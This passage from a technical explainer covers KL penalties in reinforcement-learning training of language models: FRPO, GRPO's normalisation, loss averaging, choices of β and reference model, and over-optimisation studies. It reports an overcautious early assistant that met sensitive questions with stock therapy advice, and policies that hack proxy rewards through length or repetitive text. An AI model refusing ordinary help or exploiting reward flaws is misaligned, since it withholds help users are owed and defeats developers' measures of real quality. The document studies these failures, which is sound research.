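PPO with a penalty in the reward can already include later penalties, because its advantages count the rewards still to come. GRPO lost this when its developers moved the penalty into the loss. Yao and colleagues put it back with a method called Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), which works as follows:

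1. Compute each response's GRPO advantage from the task reward alone.
2. For each token, add up the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.
3. Multiply this sum by β and subtract it from the token's advantage.
4. Treat the result as a fixed number and apply PPO's usual importance ratio and clipping.

When β is 0.01 and a token has 8 nats of divergence still to come, its advantage falls by 0.08. The log-ratios are already available, so the change takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through either model.

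Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 maths problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows their results, in percent, averaged over six maths benchmarks. Pass@16 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, and mean@16 is the share of all attempts that succeed.

| Model and measure | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | FRPO |
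|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, pass@16 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B, pass@16 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B, pass@16 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| 1.7B, mean@16 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| 4B, mean@16 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| 30B, mean@16 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 53.6 |

FRPO did much better than the alternatives on the 30-billion-parameter model, which activates about 3 billion parameters per token. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty in the loss did better on both measures. The benefit doesn't grow steadily with size, but each setting had only one training run, so this pattern could easily come from variation between runs. The published standard deviations don't measure that variation because they come from resampling the answers.

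FRPO and GRPO also differ in more than whether later tokens' log-ratios count toward a token's penalty. FRPO applies the importance ratio to the penalty, which GRPO does not do in its loss term, and the hyperparameter tables give a β only for FRPO. Testing a version that subtracts only each token's own log-ratio from its advantage would show how much the later log-ratios contribute.

FRPO uses k1 by default. Yao and colleagues argue that k3 is a poor choice for this sum because it is never negative, so every later token adds to the penalty. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though, the reverse-KL version with k3 averaged 52.4% on pass@16, about the same as the k1 version. When they tried to offset the one-sided penalty by subtracting the batch's average token KL for each remaining token, the pass@16 average fell to 47.9%. A single average is a crude prediction of the remaining divergence,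 which depends heavily on the text generated so far.

### Dividing by the reward's standard deviation

FRPO adds the penalty after GRPO has normalised the task reward. The alternative is to subtract the whole response's penalty from its reward before normalising. Every token in the response would then receive the same adjustment, and the division during normalisation would rescale the penalty.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Yao and colleagues work out the effect of the division on a large group. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's average gradient is then

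∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p]

so GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p and not p itself. With the penalty in the reward, the same division applies to both parts. If the penalty itself adds little to the standard deviation, the effective coefficient is 2β on a prompt with p = 0.5, 3.3β at 0.9 and 10β at 0.99.

Yao and colleagues call this placement structurally incorrect, but that depends on which objective the developer wants. On a single prompt, the division multiplies the gradients of the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so it doesn't move the point where they balance. That point is still the reweighted reference distribution π*. The division mainly changes how much each prompt counts in training. With the penalty outside the normalised reward, as in FRPO, the optimum itself moves. In the earlier three-response example at β = 0.25, π* is right 96% of the time, while the best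 policy for 2 arcsin √p minus the penalty is right every time. (In practice the reward's push disappears once every sampled answer is right.)

The practical case against normalising the penalty with the reward is stronger. GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed at all three model sizes. The small group size of five responses probably contributed. If the policy is right 90% of the time, all five answers are right in 59% of groups. The rewards in those groups differ only by the penalty, so normalising them cancels β, as described earlier.

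In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the runs with k1 in the reward also used groups of five and the same open-source training library, verl, but they skipped the division and were stable. This contrast suggests that the division contributed to the collapse, although the two projects also differed in their models and response lengths. The runs with k3 in the reward also skipped the division and still collapsed, so skipping it doesn't make every penalty in the reward safe.

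### Four ways to average

Suppose a batch has two responses. One has 100 tokens with a KL of 0.05 nats per token, for a total of 5 nats. The other has 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 10 nats. The table shows four ways to combine the token KLs into one number, before multiplying by β. The fixed divisor assumes a maximum response length of 8,192 tokens.

| Method | Result | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response |
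|---|---|---|---|
| Sum per response, then mean over responses | 7.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean per response, then mean over responses | 0.03 | 1/200 | 1/2,000 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.0136 | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |
| Sum over all tokens, divided by 2 × 8,192 | 0.0009 | 1/16,384 | 1/16,384 |

The basic policy-gradient code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* adds up the log-probabilities in each response and then averages over responses. GRPO's standard formula averages over the tokens in each response, and *A Comedy of Estimators* divides by the number of tokens in the batch. The fixed divisor comes from Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. According to *Loss Types*, a documentation page for the Swift training library, this divisor is the number of responses times the maximum response length.

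Only the mean per response weights tokens differently across responses. It gives each token of the long response a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one, and the long response contributes a sixth of the total penalty. With the other three methods, the long response contributes two thirds.

Dr. GRPO changed the divisor because of its effect on the reward. *GRPO and Its Improvements*, by xinli95, describes the diagnosis behind the change, which is that GRPO tends to lengthen responses, especially wrong ones. With a mean per response, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000, so training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which removes the problem described above for penalties in the reward.

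The mean over all tokens has a different drawback. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that it makes the relative weight of right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If wrong answers are on average ten times as long as right ones, their relative weight is ten times what it would be at equal lengths.

Huang and colleagues compared the mean per response with the mean over all tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, using groups of 16 responses and 500 training steps. Neither was consistently better. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on about 17,000 maths problems, reached a peak average accuracy of 49.5% with the mean per response and 48.8% with the mean over all tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 53,000 problems, reached 34.1% with the mean per response and 35.4% with the mean over all tokens. They explain that averaging over all tokens helps when response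 lengths vary widely, but does harm when right and wrong answers differ in length.

The paper's own method averages separately over the tokens of right and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of responses in its group. It had the highest accuracy at the end of training in three of four settings, leading by 2.1 percentage points in one and by 0.3 in each of the other two.

These experiments used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, so they only test the reward term. The penalty has no positive and negative sides to balance, so the reason for separating right and wrong answers doesn't apply to it. If a group has one short right answer and one long wrong answer, the balanced method takes a mean over each response, so each token's penalty gets less weight in the long answer than in the short one. A developer could avoid this by averaging the penalty over all tokens and using the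 balanced method only for the reward.

### What the averaging does to β

The four results in the table range from 7.5 to 0.0009 for the same two responses, so readers can't compare KL curves from different projects without knowing how each was averaged. To compare values of β, they also need to know what the reward term was divided by.

Dividing the reward term and the KL penalty by the same number leaves their relative weight unchanged, so β still sets the same trade-off at each token. GRPO does this when it averages both terms over the tokens in each response.

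The cancellation fails if the two terms have different divisors. Suppose the code sums the reward term over each response but takes the mean of the penalty over all tokens. In the two-response batch, the penalty is 550 times weaker relative to the reward than if the code summed both, so a β of 0.01 would have the effect of about 0.00002.

A penalty in the reward raises the same issue, because the code can subtract either the response's total log-ratio or its mean, scaled by β. At β = 0.01, using the total lowers the short response's reward by 0.05 and the long one's by 0.10. Using the mean lowers them by only 0.0005 and 0.0001. Raising β to 10 would bring the long response's penalty back to 0.10, but it would raise the short one's to 0.50. Matching the total requires multiplying β by the response's length, so no single β works for a batch of mixed lengths.

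Subtracting the mean also creates an incentive to pad. If the policy lengthens the short response by 100 tokens on which the two models agree, the total stays at 5 nats but the mean falls from 0.05 to 0.025 nats per token. Subtracting the total doesn't reward this padding, since the penalty grows only where the extra text diverges from the reference model.

When the penalty is in the loss, the gradient treats each response's length as fixed, so averaging the penalty over the response's tokens doesn't directly reward padding. But long responses can still drift from the reference model with less penalty. All responses share the same weights, so changes learned from rewards on short answers can also alter long ones, and averaging makes the penalty on each token of a 1,000-token answer only a tenth as strong as on each token of a 100-token answer. This matters most when all the answers in a group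 are right, because their advantages are zero and only the penalty contributes to their gradient.

### Settings in common libraries

Huang and colleagues report that verl averages over all tokens by default, although GRPO's original formula averages within each response. Running "GRPO" in verl with default settings may therefore weight tokens differently from *DeepSeekMath*. Swift offers both the mean over all tokens, which it calls BNPO, and Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor. The GRPO loss in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library also lets users choose the averaging method.

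The mean over all tokens depends on which tokens the code counts. Huang and colleagues define it within each group of responses to one prompt, while Swift's formula covers the whole batch. Many trainers also split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory. If each piece holds one response and the code averages within the pieces first, the two-response example gives 0.03 instead of 0.0136. The code would then be computing the average of the per-response means, even with the setting "mean over all tokens".

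Libraries also differ in where they put the penalty. Tang and Munos cite the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct as examples where the penalty adds up separate token losses and so omits the later terms. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings needed to put k1 in the reward in three libraries. In verl, the developer turns on the option for KL in the reward and sets the penalty type to "kl". SkyRL has a similar option and a separate choice of estimator. In OpenRLHF, the developer selects k1 and leaves the KL-loss option off. None of these settings by itself removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a developer using them with GRPO has to check that separately.

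For a penalty in the loss, verl has an option that reports the value of the k3 estimator but uses the gradient of k2, as Yao and colleagues explain. The logged number is then an unbiased estimate of the token KL, and the update follows the gradient of the reverse KL at each token. The update still does not account for a token's effect on later text.

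## Setting the penalty's strength and choosing the reference

The developer must also choose β and the reference model, and the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose a task requires a marker around the final answer, and the marker has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model. A policy that always writes the marker has a log-ratio of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at that token. With a summed penalty, this token lowers the reward by 0.69 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0007 at β = 0.0001. If the reference model also always writes the marker, the log-ratio is zero, so there is no penalty at that token at either value of β.

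### A fixed coefficient or a target divergence

The simplest approach is to pick β before training and leave it alone. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation. But they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For the story continuations that people judged, they instead set a target for the sequence KL and let a feedback controller adjust β. At each update the controller computes

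e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the target is 10 nats. If the measured KL is 11 nats, e is 0.1 and β rises to 0.101. If the measured KL is 14 nats, the raw error of 0.4 is over the limit, so e is capped at 0.2 and β rises to 0.102. β can change by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double. The target was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for vivid ones.

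A divergence target doesn't need to change when the rewards are rescaled. In the earlier three-response example, a divergence of 0.5 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.47. Doubling all the rewards would raise that β to 0.94, and the controller would find the new value automatically. How tight a target is depends on the length of the text, since ten nats is 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens but about 0.001 over 8,000. A target can also be unreachable. In the three-response example, no optimum at any β is more than 1.20 nats from the reference model, so a controller with a target of 2 nats would keep lowering β toward zero.

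The controller also reacts slowly. While the divergence is below 80% of the target, β falls by 2% per update. After 100 such updates, β is at 13% of its starting value, and recovering takes about 100 updates in the other direction. A policy that moves quickly in the meantime can far overshoot the target. This may explain a result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which compared PPO with and without an adaptive controller. With the controller and a starting β of 0.05, the reward began to drop partway through the run because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

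Some developers also check the divergence themselves. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes PPO training toward several writing styles at once, with an adaptive controller and starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because they had found that such runs tended to earn reward by producing repetitive text.

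### Published values of β

Values of β have fallen much lower since 2019. Zhang and Ba used 0.001. Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, used 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL*, a report on unusually long training runs. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, includes a KL term in its training objective but lists β as 0.0 among its hyperparameters. A KL term in a paper's formula therefore does not prove that the penalty was active.

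| Recipe | Model and task | β | Placement and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774M, summarisation | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | In the reward, summed over the response |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 7B, mathematics | 0.04 | In the loss, mean per response |
| Zhang and Ba | 1.5B, mathematics | 0.001 | In the loss, mean per response |
| Zhang and Ba | 3B, question answering with search | 0.001 | In the loss, mean over all tokens |
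| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5B, mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions | 0.0001 | In the loss, using verl, whose default is the mean over all tokens |
| *DeepTool* | Tool use | 0 | In the loss, mean over all tokens |

Differences in averaging probably don't explain this trend, because dividing the reward term and the penalty by the same number doesn't change their relative weight. Ziegler's team and the GRPO recipes also scale the reward by a standard deviation, though they measure it on different samples. The fall in β from 0.1 to 0.0001 therefore looks like a real weakening of the penalty.

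At β = 0.0001 and a reward of 1, the optimum multiplies the weight of each right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a penalty this weak can't outweigh the reward for correctness at the optimum. It can only influence choices the reward doesn't distinguish between, such as the wording of a solution or the balance between two correct methods, and slow the drift caused by noisy updates.

### Base model, instruction-tuned model or earlier checkpoint

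According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has had supervised training on example conversations, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. When training starts from a pretrained base model, that model is the natural reference. But a base model seldom follows instructions or writes long chains of reasoning, so the penalty increases as the policy learns to do either. An instruction-tuned reference already has much of this behaviour, so the policy can show it with little penalty. If the reference is an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the policy can also keep the gains from the previous stage with little penalty, along with any faults that stage introduced.

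The reference can be a modified version of a trained model. For the continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books and then divided its logits by 0.7, which sharpens the distribution. A token that had been 50 times as probable as another became about 270 times as probable. The reference therefore gave unlikely tokens less probability than the underlying network did, which increased the penalty for producing them.

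The same project gives some evidence of how much the starting point matters. The team used the same kind of human feedback to train two sets of summarisation models, one starting from the pretrained model and the other from a version that had already been trained on human summaries with supervised learning.

| Result | Reddit posts, from pretrained | Reddit posts, from supervised | News, from pretrained | News, from supervised |
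|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Summaries judged accurate, out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Share preferred by labellers | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |

The models that started from the supervised version continued to paraphrase as it did, even though paraphrasing made them less accurate and less popular with labellers. Whenever the team changed the reference, it also changed the starting weights, so the penalty may have had little to do with this. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reference with more training is a better one.

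### Replacing the reference during training

A fixed reference becomes a heavier restraint as the policy improves. The NVIDIA team behind *Scaling Up RL* observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and slow further learning, so they replaced the reference from time to time. Their procedure was:

1. Train with GRPO and a KL penalty, while tracking scores on a validation set, the divergence, the entropy and the length of responses.
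2. When validation scores fall or stop improving, copy a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference model.
3. Clear the optimiser's internal state, which holds running averages of past gradients.
4. Continue training, with changes to the data, the reward or the settings if needed.

It is surprising that the KL term could dominate at β = 0.0001. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient of the penalty on any logit can't exceed β. A single sampled token can have a much larger effect, but its weight reaches 1 only if the reference model gives that token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. If the penalty did hold training back, the most likely cause is tokens whose probability under the policy had fallen close to zero.

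The team applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on long reasoning texts. Training consisted of eight successive runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Toward the end of the first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores rose again. The team combined later resets with other changes, such as using 32 responses per prompt instead of 16. Over all eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles.

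Those gains come from the whole training recipe and can't be attributed to the change of reference alone. Even the cleanest comparison, between the first two runs, changed both the reference and the optimiser state, and stale gradient averages could cause instability on their own. The choice of snapshot also matters, because copying the policy after its scores have fallen makes the worse policy the new reference.

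*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives how resetting the reference changes the optimum. Each round multiplies the current reference distribution by exp(r/β). Together, k rounds multiply the original reference by exp(kr/β), which gives the optimum for a single run at β/k. The table applies this to the three-response example, with four rounds at β = 1 and exact optimisation in each round.

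| Round | Probability of a right answer | KL from that round's reference, in nats | KL from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The final policy is the optimum at β = 0.25. A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference never sees a value above 0.12 nats, although the policy has moved one nat from the original model. Once the reference moves, the penalty limits only the movement in each round, not the total. With enough rounds, a policy trained with a large β can approach the same endpoint as one trained with a tiny β. Measuring the total movement requires keeping the original model and periodically scoring some of the policy's text with it.

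Resets and a lower β aren't quite interchangeable. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, the two achieved equivalent reward model scores, as the formula predicts, but resets gave significantly higher true reward. Calculating the final optimum can't explain this difference, so the paper's explanation is based on the path that training takes. Several short, strongly restrained stages may lead to a better policy than one long, loosely restrained stage.

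### A reference that follows the policy

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. Their reference model's weights are an *exponential moving average* (EMA) of the policy's weights. Every ten training iterations, the trainer sets

reference weights = 0.99 · reference weights + 0.01 · policy weights

The original model's share of this average halves about every 690 iterations. The method averages the models' weights rather than their probabilities, and averaging weights usually works when the networks share a starting point. Similar averages have long been used as slow-moving targets in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

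Their analysis shows how this changes the restraint. Near the reference, the KL is approximately quadratic in the distance between the two sets of weights, so the pull back grows in proportion to that distance. Take one direction in weight space in which the reward pushes with constant strength g and the KL has curvature λ. With learning rate α and a fixed reference, the policy moves until the pull equals the push and then stops, at a distance of g/(βλ). If the reference instead updates at every step with averaging coefficient η, the policy settles at a constant distance ahead of it:

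lag = α·g / [(1 − η) + α·β·λ]

Both then keep moving, each step covering (1 − η) times the lag. The penalty now limits speed, but the distance from the original model can grow for as long as the reward favours further movement. With η = 0.99, movement in a direction where αβλ = 0.01 is half as fast as it would be without a penalty, and movement in flatter directions is faster. The system becomes unstable if αβλ exceeds 1 + η in any direction. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps and slowly changing conditions, while the experiments used the Adam optimiser, so it is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

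The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems at β = 0.001. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Test set | Before training | GRPO | With a moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
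| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The moving reference also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The improvement is consistent but modest, similar to the gain in the earlier search-engine test. Some of it could come from a weaker penalty, since a moving reference restrains the model less. A fair comparison would use a fixed reference with a smaller β.

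### The case for removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made the best-known case for dropping the reference model in reasoning training. The paper argues that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the paper considers the KL penalty unnecessary. Instead of a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit, *DAPO* used a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

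*DAPO* (2025) showed that large-scale training can work without the penalty. Its training raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to 50% accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems. DeepSeek's training of the same base model had reached 47% in twice as many steps. Many later projects followed *DAPO* in dropping the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs. Mistral AI's *Magistral* found the penalty a hindrance for similar reasons.

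But the results don't show how much removing the penalty helped. The paper's ablation starts from plain GRPO at 30% and adds five changes to reach 50%, none of which is removing the KL term. The argument also doesn't establish that the policy needs none of the penalty's effects, only that the penalty can be expected to get in the way when the policy moves far from the starting model.

The DAPO team needed other ways to get two of those effects. The first is the penalty's built-in entropy bonus. With ordinary PPO or GRPO, the policy's entropy collapsed early in training, so the team raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 to let improbable tokens gain probability faster. The second is readable text. Rewarding checked answers is harder to exploit than a learned score, but it doesn't reward readable text. The team saw gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, which they blamed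 on averaging the loss within each response. They switched to the mean over all tokens and added a penalty for excessive length.

### The case for keeping it

*Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, accepts part of this argument but points out that it mostly applies to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, an ability worth preserving. With plain GRPO and no penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001, DAPO's wider clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus all reduced the problem to varying degrees. The final recipe combined the penalty with the wider clipping and left out the adaptive bonus because it needed careful tuning.

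This is fair evidence that a small penalty can help, but other methods had the same effect. The penalty also didn't prevent degenerate text. In the third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop, so the team had to add another penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

Zhang and Ba report that they needed a small positive β to prevent training from collapsing when they updated all the weights of models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. DAPO's 32-billion-parameter run didn't collapse without a penalty, so not every run needs one. The need probably depends on the starting model, on what else limits how far the policy moves, and on how old the training text is, since a small penalty also stabilised the asynchronous runs described earlier. A later section covers whether dropping the penalty makes a model forget what it could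 do before.

### What laboratories report

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the most informative account of the penalty in a large production model, though its description of the training method gives no values of β. DeepSeek kept GRPO's KL term but varied its strength by domain, and found that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. It trained the final model on reasoning, tool use and general requests in a single stage. Rules determined the rewards for reasoning and tool use, while a generative reward model scored the general requests against criteria for each prompt. A reward model of this kind is easier to exploit than a rule, which is a plausible reason to keep a stronger penalty outside mathematics, though DeepSeek doesn't give a reason itself.

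DeepSeek also changed the penalty's formula by multiplying k3 by the importance weight described earlier. The uncorrected version had put very large weights on tokens to which the policy gave almost no probability, which added noise and made training unstable. The objective averages over each response, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but the advantage is now the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. A β from the older recipe would therefore have a different effect here.

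DeepSeek says it built DeepSeek-V4 by first training separate specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merging them into one model by on-policy distillation. The model card's summary of this process gives no KL setting, and *DeepTool* shows that we can't infer from the use of GRPO whether the penalty was on. During distillation, the specialists replace the frozen reference model.

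Zhang and Ba cite DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as large training runs that still use KL regularisation. But they also list Kimi's loss among those that follow from a target built by reweighting the sampling policy, so its KL term may keep the policy close to its previous version, as PPO's limit does, rather than to a frozen reference.

How practitioners set the penalty seems to depend on the kind of reward. Lambert describes a KL penalty toward a reference model as the most popular regulariser in training on human preferences, used in most implementations as of 2026. There is no such agreement for verifiable rewards. Some published runs use no penalty, others use very small coefficients, and DeepSeek uses separate settings for each domain.

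### The cost of holding the reference

A reference model needs memory for its weights and one forward pass over every response. Because it is frozen, it needs no gradients or optimiser state. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference takes 14 gigabytes. Training a policy of the same size with Adam in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 112 gigabytes, so the reference adds an eighth. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, a second copy at two bytes per parameter would take 3.2 terabytes.

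The extra computation is also moderate. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes four. Generating a response and training on it once therefore takes about eight operations, and the reference pass adds two, or a quarter. Running time usually increases by less, because generation is the slow part. *DAPO* notes that when generation and training alternate, generating the longest responses usually takes most of the time. A moving-average reference uses no more memory than a fixed one, since it replaces the fixed copy.

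Low-rank adapters remove most of the extra memory the reference needs. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 entries between them, or 0.8% of the number in W. Switching the adapter off gives exactly the starting model, so the same weights in memory can serve as both policy and reference, and only the extra forward pass remains. The multi-style project described earlier chose adapters because its computing resources were limited.

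The shortcut works only if the reference is the model underneath the adapter. To use a later checkpoint, the trainer can keep a frozen copy of the adapter from that point, which is small, and switch between it and the current one. For a moving average, averaging B and A separately doesn't average their product. For example, if both are single numbers that go from 1 to 3, the product goes from 1 to 9, with an average of 5, but the averaged factors multiply to 4. The trainer can still use the averaged factors as a reference, but they define a slightly different model from an average of the full weights.

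## Whether the penalty limits reward hacking and unwanted drift

*Over-optimisation* occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. It results from *reward hacking*, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task better. A KL penalty discourages any divergence from the reference model, whether harmful or useful, so it can prevent over-optimisation only if harmful changes require more divergence than useful ones.

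### How reward and quality change with divergence

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained chat assistants of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. The finding mentioned earlier, that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL, comes from this paper. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL in proportion to the square of that size, so doubling the change doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL.

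To detect over-optimisation without new human ratings, researchers split their comparison data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score the policy's responses. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. This check can miss flaws that both models share.

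The KL coefficient in these runs was 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. On their scale, a score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. The team wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Some of their earlier policies had drifted badly and answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as a recommendation to seek therapy. The team blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for a helpful answer.

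Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the loss of quality more directly. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used the gold model's score to check whether the responses were really improving.

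They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n has a known KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses costs 5.9 nats. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

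The score starts at zero for the initial policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b describes how quickly the gains turn into losses. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when the KL is 7.4 times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.8 at a KL of 20 nats, fall to 1.4 by 60 nats and reach zero at 148. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

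Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to the optimised text becoming unlike the text the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, selecting for a high proxy score still raises true quality, on average by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

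### The penalty compared with early stopping

None of those reinforcement-learning runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A larger coefficient made the run settle at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run at that divergence. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the run early.

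At the same KL, penalised policies scored higher than unpenalised ones on the proxy but no higher on the gold model, so the gap between the two scores was wider. One possible reason is that a penalised policy trains for many more steps before it reaches a given KL, and during those steps it learns to produce text that exploits the proxy. If so, the effect should weaken as the proxy improves, because a nearly perfect proxy's score can't rise without the gold score rising too. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. They noticed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

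Even if the penalty is only a form of early stopping, it can be useful. Stopping at the right moment requires a trustworthy measure of quality during the run, while a penalty brings the policy to rest without one. But someone still has to choose β. If the proxy reward grows as c√KL, the penalised objective is c√KL − β · KL, which is highest at

KL = c² / (4β²)

Halving β therefore quadruples the divergence at which the policy settles. With c = 0.5, a β of 0.025 stops the policy at 100 nats. A β of 0.001 would not stop it until 62,500 nats, far beyond the range in which anyone has observed the square-root pattern. Such a distant stopping point is consistent with the very small effect that Bai and colleagues attributed to their penalty. The stopping point need not fall at the peak of the gold score, because c and β do not measure the proxy's errors.

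### Later tests of the curves

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which need no separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in d, the form that Gao's team used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall seems better established than the exact equation. The study also found that policies with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so a tight limit on divergence can leave a policy with little room to do more than raise its score in the easiest way.

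Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy learns about them only from M comparisons, its average gain in true reward is at most

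σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

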